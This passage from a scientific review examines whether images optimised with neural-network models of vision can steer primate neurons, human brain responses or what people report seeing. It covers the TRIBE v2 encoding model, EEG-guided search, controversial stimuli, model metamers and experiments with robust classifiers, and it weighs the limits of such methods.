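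A second test used controversial stimuli, which one model predicted would excite a site and the other predicted would suppress it. Firing changed in the direction the adversarially trained model predicted, opposite to the ordinary model's prediction, according to Wang (2025), in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*.

These results come from a handful of carefully chosen sites and one network design. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a larger version of the experiment that covered five macaques, three visual areas and ten networks. Nearly all the networks predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well, but adversarially trained versions of both ResNet and a vision transformer, a design based on self-attention, consistently gave the intended control, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. The advantage of adversarial training therefore isn't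 limited to ResNet-50 or to face-selective neurons.

Prince's group published its systematic evaluation in 2026, and Reznik and colleagues cite it as evidence that adversarially trained models give stronger control over neurons. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) summarises three of the evaluation's findings. Good prediction didn't guarantee control. The models that failed at control tended to add fine detail that had little effect on neurons. Some of those models could still predict which images made with other models would work.

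Their explanation starts from how researchers fit an encoding model. Fitting finds a weight for each feature of an image, but fine detail varies relatively little between photographs, so the recordings say little about how much weight it should get. Suppose a neuron responds only to a coarse feature $u$, which has a variance of 1 in natural photographs, and ignores a fine feature $v$, which has a variance of 0.01. A fitted model might mistakenly predict

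$$\hat r = u + 3v.$$

If the two features vary independently, the model's predictions still correlate with the neuron's true response at $1/\sqrt{1.09} \approx 0.96$. But a search that follows the model's weights will change $v$ three times as much as $u$. For a total change of length 1, the feature that the neuron responds to changes by only about 0.32, although the model predicts that the response will rise by about 3.2.

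The same example explains the third finding. If another model produces an image by changing only $u$, the faulty model predicts its effect correctly, because its weight for $u$ is right. The theory describes simple linear models, and real networks are far more complicated. Still, it suggests that models that can't steer neurons themselves may be useful for checking images made with a better model.

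## Models fitted to people's recorded responses to pictures and film, 2025 and 2026

Very few people have electrodes in their visual cortex, so a model of human vision usually has to learn from weaker signals: brain scans, electrical recordings from the scalp, or the answers people give. Collecting enough of these takes many hours. Searching for an image by testing candidates on a person, without a model, would take far longer.

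### The cost of doing without a model

The search needs a gradient. Without a model, an experimenter could estimate one by changing a single pixel value, measuring the response again, and repeating this for every value:

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{r(x + h\,e_i) - r(x)}{h},$$

where $e_i$ changes only value $i$ and $h$ is the size of the change. Suppose each measurement takes one two-second trial and contains no noise at all. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels then needs

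$$150{,}528 \times 2\ \text{seconds} \approx 84\ \text{hours}$$

for a single gradient. Gaziv's team took at least 200 gradient steps per image, which at this rate would mean almost two years of viewing without a break.

An image generator with 128 input numbers reduces the time for one gradient to $128 \times 2 = 256$ seconds, or about four minutes. The search is then limited to pictures the generator can produce, so it is poorly suited to making small changes to a particular photograph.

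Real responses also vary from trial to trial. Suppose that a change along one of the 128 dimensions shifts the response by a tenth of the standard deviation of this variation. Even if the experimenter already knows the response to the starting image exactly, it takes 400 trials to make the shift twice its standard error. Testing the dimensions one at a time would take 28 hours per gradient. Changing all 128 together is much faster, with each dimension raised on half the trials and lowered on the other half in a balanced pattern, because each trial then carries information about every dimension. If the effects simply add up, 400 trials are enough for the whole gradient, which takes about 13 minutes. A search of 200 steps would still take 44 hours. This method doesn't make the search over pixels practical, because estimating 150,528 unknown slopes takes at least 150,528 measurements.

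A fitted model avoids this cost, because people only have to supply the recordings once.

### What people have looked at, and for how long

Most of the data come from functional MRI, a type of brain scan that measures changes in blood oxygen. The signal peaks about five seconds after a picture appears. A leading collection for photographs is the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains about 30,000 responses from each of eight people. At four seconds per picture, each person spent about 33 hours viewing. Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) used the dataset to fit models of these eight people in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, and copied its timing for their own scans.

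Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp. It tracks the brain's response to the millisecond but shows only roughly where it occurs. *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) fitted models to a set of EEG recordings called THINGS-EEG2.

Researchers can also fit models without brain recordings. Similarity judgments, in which people rate how alike two pictures are or pick the odd one out of three, show which differences matter to them. Category choices record what people say a picture shows, which is closer to what an attacker would want to change. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, collected choices about ambiguous handwritten digits. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability on Facial Expressions* (2025)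 did the same for faces.

| Data set | What people did | People | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Scenes Dataset | Viewed photographs in a scanner | 8 | About 33 hours each |
| Courtois NeuroMod, public part | Watched a television series and films in a scanner | 4 | 269 hours in total |
| BOLD Moments | Watched 1,102 three-second clips in a scanner | 10 | 62 hours in total |
| Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database | Watched one full-length film each in a scanner | 86 | 161 hours in total |
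| Human Connectome Project, film part | Watched about an hour of film each in a stronger scanner | 176 | 179 hours in total |
| THINGS-EEG2 | Viewed photographs while wearing electrodes | 10 | Four showings of each training picture |
| variMNIST | Named ambiguous digits | 246 | 116,715 answers |
| varEmotion | Named ambiguous facial expressions | 66 | 22,450 answers |

The noise ceiling differs greatly between these kinds of data. For scans, researchers can estimate it by showing the same film twice. If $\rho_{\text{self}}$ is the correlation between a person's responses to the two showings, a standard formula for the best correlation a model could reach is

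$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1 + 1/\rho_{\text{self}}}}.$$

When the two showings correlate at 0.2, for example, the ceiling is about 0.58.

Li and colleagues give a cautious estimate of the ceiling for THINGS-EEG2, an average of 0.39 between 60 and 500 milliseconds after a picture appears. The best of their nine models scored 0.34, or 87% of the ceiling. The ceiling is low because much of the recorded signal is noise, so a model can come close to it while leaving out most of what the brain does with a picture.

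People's choices have a similar problem when few people judge each picture. Each digit image in variMNIST received about six answers. If people in general are split evenly between two digits, the share choosing one of them in a sample of six has a standard error of about 20 percentage points.

### TRIBE, a model of people watching film

The largest effort to use such recordings is Meta's TRIBE, short for "trimodal brain encoder", which predicts brain scans from a film's pictures, sound and dialogue. D'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (*TRIBE*, 2025) trained the first version on scans of the four people in the public part of Courtois NeuroMod, who had watched six seasons of *Friends* and four films. The model predicted the average activity in each of 1,000 regions covering the cortex, and won the Algonauts 2025 competition against more than 260 teams.

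The model's predictions correlated with the measured activity at 0.32 for a new season of *Friends* and 0.21 for unfamiliar kinds of film. Among the unfamiliar films, the correlation ranged from 0.17 for a silent Charlie Chaplin film to 0.26 for *Pulp Fiction*. On average, the model reached 54% of the noise ceiling. D'Ascoli and colleagues describe this as 54% of the explainable variance, but variance is proportional to the square of the correlation, so the share is closer to 30%. The model came closest to the ceiling in regions for hearing and language. In the primary visual cortex, a version that received only the pictures did better than the full model.

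D'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, describe the second version, TRIBE v2. For the visual part, it works as follows:

1. Every half second, the preceding four seconds of film go into V-JEPA 2, a network that had already learned from video without any brain data. Its parameters stay fixed.
2. The program averages V-JEPA 2's internal activity over all positions in the picture.
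3. A smaller network combines these averages with features of the sound and the words over 100 seconds.
4. A final layer, with separate weights for each person, converts the result into a predicted response at 20,484 points on the cortex, once per second.

Only steps 3 and 4 contain parameters fitted to scans. Averaging over positions keeps the model manageable but discards much of the information about where things are in the picture. D'Ascoli and colleagues expect this to hurt predictions for early visual areas. It would also handicap a guide model for changes that depend on position, such as moving the outline of an ear.

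The team trained TRIBE v2 on 452 hours of scans from 25 people, then tested it on 695 others. A tenth of the training used a shared final layer that received no information about whose brain it was predicting, so that the model could make predictions for new people. For the Human Connectome Project films, the predictions correlated with the group's average response at nearly 0.4, about twice the typical correlation between one participant's scan and the group average. This difference is partly due to the noise in a single scan.

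Predicting an individual's responses is harder and requires some data from that person. After further training on up to an hour of scans per person, TRIBE v2 scored two to four times as high as a simpler model trained from scratch on the same individual. Accuracy also rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the training data, and it had not levelled off.

The amount of human data a guide model needs depends on its task. In 2023, Gaziv's team changed most people's answers using networks that had not been fitted to human responses. Predicting how the average person's cortex responds to film took hundreds of hours of recordings from a few people, and tuning that prediction to a new person took up to one more hour.

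### How far the predictions extend beyond film

Attacks on observers mostly use still pictures, but TRIBE v2 was trained on moving ones. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026) turned photographs into three-second films without motion so that the model could process them, and describes this use as far outside the model's training. Nevertheless, when D'Ascoli and colleagues simulated classic experiments with still pictures flashed for one second, the model predicted stronger responses to faces, places, bodies and written characters in the brain areas known to respond most strongly to each.

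A less familiar test gave a more mixed result. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026) used TRIBE v2 to simulate an earlier experiment that compared two kinds of visual display. The model predicted the direction of the difference correctly in 11 of 14 areas of cortex, though in one of those 11 the predicted difference was very close to zero. Random guessing would get at least 11 right about 3% of the time if the areas were independent, but neighbouring parts of the brain are not.

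The bigger problem for an attacker is that TRIBE v2 predicts brain activity, not what people see, say or do. D'Ascoli and colleagues list this among its limitations. Someone who wanted viewers to mistake a dog for a cat would first have to know which pattern of brain activity goes with that mistake. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay heatmaps* (2026) tested one simple link between predicted activity and behaviour. It combined the predicted responses at all 20,484 points into one number per second, which did not predict the parts of YouTube videos that viewers replay most. That measure ignores which regions are active, so a more specific one might do better, but somebody would have to find it and test it against behaviour.

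### Running TRIBE v2 in reverse

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, inverted the model to see what kind of picture it associates with each part of the visual cortex. They held V-JEPA 2 and TRIBE v2 fixed and searched for a still image that would strongly activate one region without activating the rest of the cortex. If $\mathcal R$ is the set of points in the target region, $\bar{\mathcal R}$ is all the other points, and $\hat y_v$ is the predicted response at point $v$, the search minimised

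$$\mathcal L = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{v\in\mathcal R}\hat y_v \;+\; \beta\,\frac{1}{|\bar{\mathcal R}|}\sum_{v\in\bar{\mathcal R}}\hat y_v \;+\; \lambda\,\|S\|^2.$$

Here $S$ describes the image as a sum of wave patterns. The first term rewards activity in the target region and the second penalises activity elsewhere, with $\beta = 1$. The third, with $\lambda = 0.001$, discourages harsh fine texture. Without the second term, the search tended to find images that activated many regions at once. Bladon and Bent ran five searches per region on one consumer graphics card, each taking 3,000 steps from a different random starting point.

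| Target region | What the region is known to respond to | What the optimised images contained | Highest predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Small edges | Dense fields of small edges and swirls | 0.155 |
| V2 | Contours and textures | Much the same, with a few more junctions | 0.138 |
| V3 | Contours and textures over larger areas | Similar patterns at a larger scale | 0.179 |
| V4 | Curves, parts of shapes, patches of colour | Organised curves at a medium scale | 0.292 |
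| MT | Motion | Streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph | 0.490 |
| Fusiform face area | Faces | Eyes, noses and mouths in varying arrangements | 0.339 |
| Parahippocampal place area | Scenes and buildings | Parallel straight lines | 0.266 |

The responses are roughly in units of the scan signal's standard deviation. Most of the images match what neuroscientists know about these regions, although the model was given no information about what each region prefers. The match is poorest for the place area, whose images don't look like places. The image for V3 was predicted to activate V4 more than V3.

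The image optimised for the face area had a predicted response of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face. A line drawing of a face scored 0.039 and random noise scored −0.020. The comparison used only one photograph, and the ratio depends on the choice of zero point. Measured from the noise score, the optimised image scored 3.6 times as high as the photograph.

Bladon and Bent left showing the images to people for future work. No such test appears to have been published by October 2026, so the fourfold figure is still an untested prediction about the brain. The monkey experiments give good reason to doubt its size, because models there usually overestimated the effect of images optimised against them. The images give another reason for doubt. When Bladon and Bent allowed colour, the search added fine texture on top of the face and reached almost the same score, 0.343.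 In monkeys, the models that added fine detail tended to be the ones that failed to control neurons.

Even if the prediction were right, the image would not be an attack on perception. It contains recognisable parts of a face, so a viewer who reported a distorted face would be describing it correctly. It was also built from random values instead of a photograph of something else, with no limit on how much the pixels could change.

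### Showing optimised images to people in a scanner

Gu and colleagues had already run this kind of test in 2023 with a simpler model. They used features from AlexNet to fit a separate model to each of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, and averaged the eight predictions. They then scanned six new people. Half of the 480 pictures in the first session were photographs and half came from an image generator. Some were meant to produce the strongest possible response in a brain area for faces, bodies or written words, and others to produce an average response.

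The pictures meant to produce a strong response did so in all three target areas. The effect was larger in people whose responses the model predicted more accurately. But generated pictures did not produce stronger responses than the best photographs in the face and body areas, and they produced significantly weaker ones in the word area. Gu's group had chosen those photographs from a pool of 72,000, a much tougher comparison than Bladon and Bent's single portrait. Generated pictures produced stronger responses than photographs in two neighbouring areas that were not targets.

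The six people also differed a lot. The correlation between two people's responses to the same pictures ranged from 0 to 0.35, and the pictures that most strongly activated an area were mostly different for each person. Gu's group therefore used the first session to build a personal model for each participant. With so little data, they did not fit a new model from the beginning but looked for the best weighted sum of the eight existing ones, plus a constant:

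$$\hat r_{\text{new}}(x) = b + \sum_{k=1}^{8} w_k\,\hat r_k(x).$$

This leaves only nine numbers to fit. *Personalized visual encoding model construction with small data* describes the approach and a second session, about four months after the first, in which participants saw pictures optimised for their own face area, for the other participants or for the group. Across the face areas, personalised generated pictures tended to work better than the others. In the area they targeted, though, their advantage over pictures made for other participants was not statistically significant.

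This work showed that a model fitted to some people can select and generate pictures that activate chosen brain areas in other people. The pictures plainly showed faces, bodies or words, and the experiment measured brain responses rather than whether people misperceived the pictures. Gifford, Jastrzębowska and colleagues (2025) have since used predicted scans for many images to study how the responses of different visual areas are related (*In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex*).

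### Live feedback from EEG

EEG is fast enough to guide a search while the person is still looking at pictures. *The VEP Booster* (2024) did this with flickering images that it changed over eight rounds to strengthen a simple signal in the EEG. Li and colleagues aimed at more meaningful images. If $g(u)$ is the EEG response to image $u$ and $f$ extracts a list of features from it, their search looks for

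$$u^* = \arg\max_u\; \mathrm{sim}\big(f(g(u)),\, y_{\text{target}}\big),$$

where $y_{\text{target}}$ contains the features of the desired response and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how closely the two lists agree. The program scores the person's response to each picture, uses the scores to estimate which changes would help, and has a diffusion model generate the next pictures. This estimate replaces the gradient.

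Ten participants each memorised a picture and then viewed a sequence of other pictures chosen by a search that their EEG guided. They also rated how similar each new picture was to the one they remembered. These ratings rose over ten rounds, although the search didn't use them. The evidence that the EEG scores tracked perceived similarity comes from only six people. The researchers excluded the other four for poor recordings, and the study's records don't contain a numerical threshold for exclusion.

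A separate task used the search to make pictures more pleasant, and average ratings rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. That search used the participants' own ratings as feedback instead of EEG, so it did not test control through brain signals. Neither task involved misperception. People who gave higher similarity ratings were probably right that the pictures had become more like the one they remembered.

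### Steering two people towards different answers

Wei and colleagues worked directly with what people report. To make their boundary images, they give a diffusion model two digit classifiers and steer the picture so that one classifier answers "3", for example, and the other answers "7". If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the classifiers assign to the digits, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the intended ones, the loss is

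$$\mathcal L = H(p_1, q_1) + H(p_2, q_2),$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is low when the two sets of probabilities agree. The diffusion model keeps the result looking like handwriting instead of noise.

Wei and colleagues showed about 20,000 such images to 400 people, who could choose any digit from 0 to 9, and excluded 154 who did poorly on check trials. For nearly 80% of the images, at least 80% of the answers were one of the two intended digits. They counted one of these images as a success if each intended digit also received at least 10% of the answers. Each image received about six answers, so one person choosing a different intended digit from the rest could be enough to meet the 10% condition.

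They then trained the classifiers on these answers, which raised accuracy at predicting people's choices on ambiguous digits by about 20%. Further training on a single person's answers added about 5% and improved predictions for 241 of the 246 participants. The classifiers had learned consistent differences between people as well as their average responses.

In the last experiment, 18 new participants each judged about 500 digits in the laboratory. The team tuned a classifier to each person, then used pairs of these classifiers to make about 180 images for each of 18 pairs of people, aiming for one person to see, for example, a 3 and the other a 7. Compared with the first round of images, the share on which the two people chose different digits, both from the intended pair, rose by only about 3 percentage points. Among those images, the share on which each person chose the digit intended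 for them rose by about 12%.

These gains are small, but they came from only 500 answers per person and show that a model of one observer can predict some of what sets that person apart. The study is also the clearest case so far of researchers fitting a model to people's choices, inverting it, and testing the images on the same people. But the images are ambiguous by design. A digit halfway between a 3 and a 7 can be read as either without error, and Wichmann and Geirhos exclude ambiguous pictures from their definition of an adversarial example.

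### Training networks to resemble the human brain

Human recordings can also shape the guide network itself, not just a layer on top of it. In neural guidance, a network learns to name objects while a second objective pushes the activity of one of its last layers towards that of a chosen region in the human brain. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier experiments with seven regions along the human pathway for recognising objects. Networks guided by any of these regions withstood adversarial attacks better than ordinary ones, and the benefit was greater for later regions. Guidance with random signals, or with brain responses to the wrong pictures, did not have the same effect, so the benefit depends on what the brain data contain and doesn't come just from adding noise to the training.

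Shao and colleagues tested one possible reason, that brain data make a network rely less on fine detail, which people can hardly see, and more on coarser structure. They attacked the guided networks and measured how much of each perturbation consisted of coarse, medium or fine patterns. In the more robust networks, more of the perturbation consisted of the coarsest patterns and of patterns in a medium range that people depend on to recognise objects. The correlation between robustness and the share in that medium range was 0.98.

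They then tried to produce the same robustness without brain data by training networks on pictures with everything scrambled outside the coarse range, the medium range or both. Relying on the medium range did not make networks more robust and sometimes made them less so, despite the correlation of 0.98. Relying on coarse patterns helped a little, although it changed the networks' preferences much more than brain data had. Shao and colleagues conclude that the shift towards coarser patterns mostly accompanies a more human-like network and doesn't explain its robustness.

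So far, only adversarial training has produced guide networks whose perturbations strongly affect what people report. Neural guidance uses human data to achieve some of the same robustness, so neurally guided networks are obvious candidates for repeating Gaziv's experiment. Shao and colleagues measured how well their networks resist attack, but did not test whether perturbations made with them change what people see.

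## Where models and people disagree, 2020 to 2026

Training on human data can bring a guide network closer to human vision, but every network tested still differs from people in some respects. A search for the image with the largest predicted effect tends to pick images whose effect the model overestimates. This is the main technical limit on inverting a model of vision, and it matters even when the model is fairly good.

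### How a search selects the model's errors

Suppose an image would truly shift people's answers by an amount $t$, and the model predicts

$$p = t + e,$$

where $e$ is the model's error for that image. Across all the candidate images, let $t$ and $e$ be independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances $\sigma_t^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. Among images with the same prediction $p$, the average true effect is

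$$\mathbb{E}[t \mid p] = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,p.$$

If the true effect and the model's error have equal variance, the chosen image has on average half the effect the model predicted, because a very high prediction usually combines a large true effect with a large error in the same direction.

For example, suppose the true effects and the model's errors both have a standard deviation of 1, and the search picks the image with the highest predicted effect out of 10,000. That prediction will be about 5.4, but the image's true effect will average 2.7. A perfect model would find an image with a true effect of about 3.9. The imperfect model therefore predicts about twice the true effect of the image it picks, but that image is still about 70% as strong as the best one available. The model's predictions correlate with the true effects at 0.71, which would be a respectable score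 for a model of the brain.

The loss is worse when the errors are larger for some images than for others:

| The model's errors, with 10,000 candidate images | Predicted effect of the chosen image | Average true effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Standard deviation of 1 everywhere | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 for half the images, which resemble photographs, and 3 for the unfamiliar other half | 11.6 | 1.2 |
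| 1 everywhere, plus an extra error of 10 for one image in 1,000 | About 12 | 1.1 |

In the third row, a test on the familiar images would give a correlation of 0.89. A search of only those images would find one with a true effect of about 3.3. Adding 5,000 unfamiliar images to the search reduces the true effect of the image it finds to 1.2, because almost all the highest predictions are now for unfamiliar images, where the model is least accurate. A pixel budget helps prevent this by keeping the search near a photograph.

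In the last row, a longer search makes the result worse. With only 100 candidates, the true effect would average about 1.6, because most searches that short would not find any of the rare large errors. A gradient search explores far more thoroughly than a choice among 10,000 images, so it is more likely to find these errors. The 2025 monkey experiments fit this account, because the models predicted larger effects than the team measured.

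Averaging several models helps if their errors are independent, but makes no difference if they all make the same errors. When the errors are independent and each model's errors are as large as the true effects, averaging two models produces two thirds of the predicted effect, and averaging ten produces 91%.

### Images on which two models contradict each other

One way to expose such errors is to search for images on which two models disagree. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, a study whose final version appeared in 2020, did this with classifiers. To find an image that model A sees as class $a$ and model B as class $b$, they used the score

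$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(a\mid x),\; 1-p_A(b\mid x),\; p_B(b\mid x),\; 1-p_B(a\mid x)\,\}.$$

This score is high only if each model assigns a high probability to its own class and a low one to the other model's class. The search started from noise, set no limit on how much the pixels could change, and kept images that scored at least 0.75.

Searching for images on which two models disagree avoids a problem with ordinary adversarial examples, where the researcher has to assume that the perturbation hasn't changed what the picture shows. Two models that give different answers can't both be right, so the researcher needs to collect human judgments only once, after the search.

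In the first experiment, 30 people judged 720 such images made with nine models of handwritten digits, along with 100 ordinary digits. They rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present, and could rate all of them at zero. In the second, 60 people judged images made with seven classifiers of small photographs from CIFAR-10.

When the search looked for images that two ordinary classifiers would label differently, the results were usually meaningless to people, even when one network confidently classified an image as a 3 and the other as a 7. Training a network on pictures without digits didn't prevent this. When one of the two digit networks had been adversarially trained with an $\ell_2$ limit, the images contained traces of real digits, and people's judgments tended to match that network's.

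The model that best predicted people's judgements of digits was generative. It had learned what images of each digit look like and chose the digit that best accounted for the picture. For the photographs, the best model was a hybrid trained to classify images and to estimate how likely they were. The adversarially trained networks came second overall, and did about as well as the hybrid on the controversial images alone. No model reached the noise ceiling.

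The ranking was different for unmodified images. Ordinary classifiers predicted people's judgements of normal digits better than the generative model did, and a network first trained on ImageNet did best on normal photographs. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), Kriegeskorte says that tests with controversial stimuli usually show that all current models are wrong, though some are clearly less wrong than others.

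### Pictures that only the network recognises

Model metamers are images that produce a response equivalent to that of a natural picture at one stage of a network. Making them takes only one model, so they can expose errors that two models share, which a contest between those models cannot. Feather and colleagues asked people to assign metamers from ten standard networks to one of 16 categories. Several of these networks were among the best at predicting brain responses.

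People could recognise metamers from the networks' early stages, which still looked much like the original. Recognition fell with each later stage and was close to chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks gave each metamer the same label as the original picture. Networks trained without labels produced similar results, and training networks to rely less on texture didn't make their metamers easier for people to recognise.

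An ordinary adversarial example shows that a network reacts to a change people ignore. An unrecognisable metamer shows the opposite fault, in which the network ignores a change that looks enormous to people. Adversarial training directly targets only the first fault, so Feather's team did not know beforehand whether it would also reduce the second. It did, whereas training with random perturbations of the same size did not. But late-stage metamers from adversarially trained networks were still harder to recognise than natural pictures, even though choosing from 16 answers let people score above chance on badly distorted images.

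Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not reliably have more recognisable metamers (the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant). How well a network predicted brain activity was also a poor guide to whether its metamers were recognisable. Someone choosing a guide model by either measure could easily pick one whose metamers people can't recognise.

Feather's team then gave each network's metamers to the other networks. Late-stage metamers from an ordinary network were usually unrecognisable to the other networks too, and people tended to recognise the metamers that other networks recognised. Much of what a network wrongly ignores is therefore specific to that network. Adversarial training removed some of these network-specific errors, which may partly explain why perturbations made using adversarially trained networks transfer to people.

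Passing this test is, by itself, weak evidence that a model sees as people do, because a model that only copied its input would have perfectly recognisable metamers but couldn't recognise anything. Failing it is more informative, since a network that classifies noise as a dog can't fully explain how people recognise dogs.

### Four robust classifiers and 60 people

Golan's images had a drawback as a test of adversarially trained networks. Images made so that two such networks would disagree were often unrecognisable, and classifiers are trained to tell categories apart, not to reject meaningless images. To get pictures that people could classify, Reznik and colleagues, including Golan, searched the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. Its pictures always contained object-like forms, though some were ambiguous.

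The generator received 128 numbers that vary the picture and a mixture of two category labels. For classifiers $f_1$ and $f_2$ with intended answers $A$ and $B$, the evolutionary search minimised

$$\mathcal L = -\log f_1(A\mid x) - \log f_2(B\mid x).$$

The four classifiers were among the most robust available for ImageNet. ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L are convolutional networks, and ViT-B and Swin-L use self-attention. All four had been trained to withstand changes of up to 4 levels in 255 to each pixel value.

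The team used four animal categories (lion, golden retriever, indigo bird and tailed frog) and four vehicle categories (race car, garbage truck, military plane and container ship). The eight categories form 56 ordered pairs of answers, and the four classifiers form six pairs. The team kept the three most controversial images for each combination of classifier pair and answer pair, for a total of $6 \times 56 \times 3 = 1{,}008$ images.

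The team excluded four people for careless responses, leaving 60. Each judged 168 of the images, so every image received ten judgements. Participants saw the two intended labels next to the picture and chose one, with no time limit. They also said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

| Whose answers the researchers compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One of the four models and a person, on images aimed at that model | 48.6% to 51.3% |
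| The majority of other people and a person, on the same images | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| One of the four models and a person, on images aimed at the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| One of 17 further robust models and a person, on all images | 67.3% on average |
| Two of the 17 further models | 67.2% on average |
| Two people | 81.3% on average |

Human confusion did not explain the models' failures on images aimed at them. Agreement between people and the models was between 45.3% and 54.5% on images that all ten viewers classified the same way, and close to 50% when people said they were certain. When confidence was taken into account, the two convolutional networks matched people weakly, scoring 0.10 and 0.15, where 1 would be a perfect match.

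The figures near 50% need careful reading because the average across the four models had to be 50%, whatever people chose. The two targeted models always gave opposite answers, and people had to choose one of those answers, so every choice agreed with exactly one model.

But the design did not force each individual model to 50% agreement. The researchers checked this by simulating participants who followed one model's predictions, with as much random variation as real people show. That model agreed with 85.5% to 87.9% of the simulated choices on images aimed at it, so the experiment would have revealed if any of the four models had described people correctly.

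The 50% result could still come from either four poor models or four good ones of similar quality. Even if two classifiers matched people on nearly every ordinary picture, the search would keep only the few on which one of them was wrong. The 17 further models are better evidence of a general gap between models and people, because the researchers used none of them to make or select the images. All 17 agreed with people significantly more often than chance, at rates from 60.7% to 73.2%, but less often than people agreed with one another. Neither larger models nor more robust ones matched people significantly better.

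These numbers also show whether the models share mistakes. Suppose each image has one answer that people favour. Two people would agree 81.3% of the time if each chose that answer independently on about 90% of trials. To agree with people 67.3% of the time, a model would have to choose it about 72% of the time. If the models' mistakes were independent, two of them would then agree on

$$0.72^2 + 0.28^2 \approx 60\%$$

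of images. They actually agreed on 67.2%, so they probably share some mistakes, and averaging them would remove only part of the error.

The sample also covers only eight categories, one image generator and English-speaking adults in the United States. All 21 models come from research on the same kind of robustness, and the team had only one trained copy of each. Participants couldn't answer "neither", so some of their agreement may come from choosing the better of two poor labels.

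People and networks also make different mistakes on images that weren't chosen to make them disagree. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) compared their answers to photographs with 12 kinds of distortion, using about 83,000 human trials. It measured one-sided confusions, such as calling dogs cats more often than cats dogs. People showed some imbalance in 71% of category pairs, with an average difference of 4 percentage points. Networks showed it in only 54% of pairs, but their average difference was 14 points because they tended to put distorted pictures into the same few categories. Training networks on distorted pictures reduced the difference to about 3 points, but the imbalance still appeared in fewer pairs than in people. A search using a network that favours a few categories could easily produce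 an image that the network puts in one of them but that has much less effect on people.

### Why images from robust networks still change people's answers

Gaziv's team had used robust networks to make people reject the original category about 90% of the time and choose a particular target about 60% of the time. Reznik and colleagues reconcile their own result with this transfer by noting that adversarial training only requires a network's answer to stay stable close to natural images. It does not directly specify where category boundaries should lie further away.

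For the networks in the 2026 experiment, "close" means at most 4 levels in 255 per value, or an $\ell_2$ size of about 6. BigGAN's images didn't have to be near any photograph. Gaziv's images always stayed within 30 of one, while two photographs are typically about 130 apart. Distance can't be the whole explanation, because 30 is ten times the limit used to train Gaziv's best guide network, and that network's boundaries remained useful well beyond that limit.

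The two searches also selected for different things. Let $t$ be how strongly an image favours "frog" over "dog" for people, and let two models predict $t + e_1$ and $t + e_2$. A search for images that the first model calls a frog and the second a dog increases the difference

$$(t + e_1) - (t + e_2) = e_1 - e_2.$$

The true effect cancels, leaving only the models' errors. If both models have errors of similar size, people will agree with each about equally often. If the first model has much smaller errors, it will assign high confidence to "frog" only when $t$ is high, and people will usually agree with it. This happened when Golan's team tested adversarially trained networks against ordinary ones.

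Gaziv's search used one model and increased $t + e$, so it could raise the sum through a real effect on people ($t$) as well as through the model's error ($e$). A network can therefore be useful for making strong changes but unreliable for images near a boundary. Checking each image against several other robust networks should remove some failures, but it would miss errors the networks share.

### Weaknesses that only one person has

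The comparisons above mostly treat people as interchangeable. Kriegeskorte (2015) raised the possibility that a brain has its own adversarial examples, which would exploit its peculiarities and fool no one else. Nobody could test this with the usual white-box search. The attacker might also have to hold the image precisely still on the viewer's retina. Kriegeskorte did not regard such weaknesses as a serious defect, since vision only has to work under natural conditions, not against an attacker with complete knowledge of the brain.

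No surrogate would reveal them. Suppose an image affects person $i$ by

$$t_i = t + d_i,$$

where $t$ is common to everyone and $d_i$ is peculiar to that person. A network trained only on labelled photographs has no information about $d_i$. Fitting it to the average response of many people doesn't help, because averaging over $n$ people reduces the variance of the peculiar part to $1/n$ of its original size.

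The comparison between models and people is also uneven, because Reznik's team searched for errors specific to each of four networks but couldn't do the same with a participant. The researchers say they can't rule out that a person targeted this way might also disagree with everybody else. This is another reason to give more weight to the 17 models that nobody targeted, which were still less like the participants than the participants were like one another.

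Feather and colleagues consider whether brains also have peculiarities like those that metamers reveal in networks, and give an argument against this idea. Adversarial training and changes to a network's design removed many of its peculiarities, so a system can recognise objects with fewer of them, although brains may still have their own.

Existing experiments provide only indirect evidence on whether people share the same visual weaknesses. When Yuan's team altered faces to mislead one monkey's neurons, the faces misled neurons in two other monkeys about as well, which suggests a shared weakness. But the search could only find weaknesses that the network guiding it could represent. Wei's team had modest success in exploiting differences between people, but only with ambiguous digits, which is very different from finding pictures that one person misperceives and everyone else sees correctly.

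A direct test would need three steps:

1. For each of several people, run a search that uses that person's own answers to choose the next images.
2. Show the final images to the same person again on new trials. The search will have favoured images that happened to get lucky responses, so the original answers would exaggerate the effect.
3. Show everyone the images made for the others. A private weakness should produce a larger effect in the person it was found in, and the difference should still be there weeks later.

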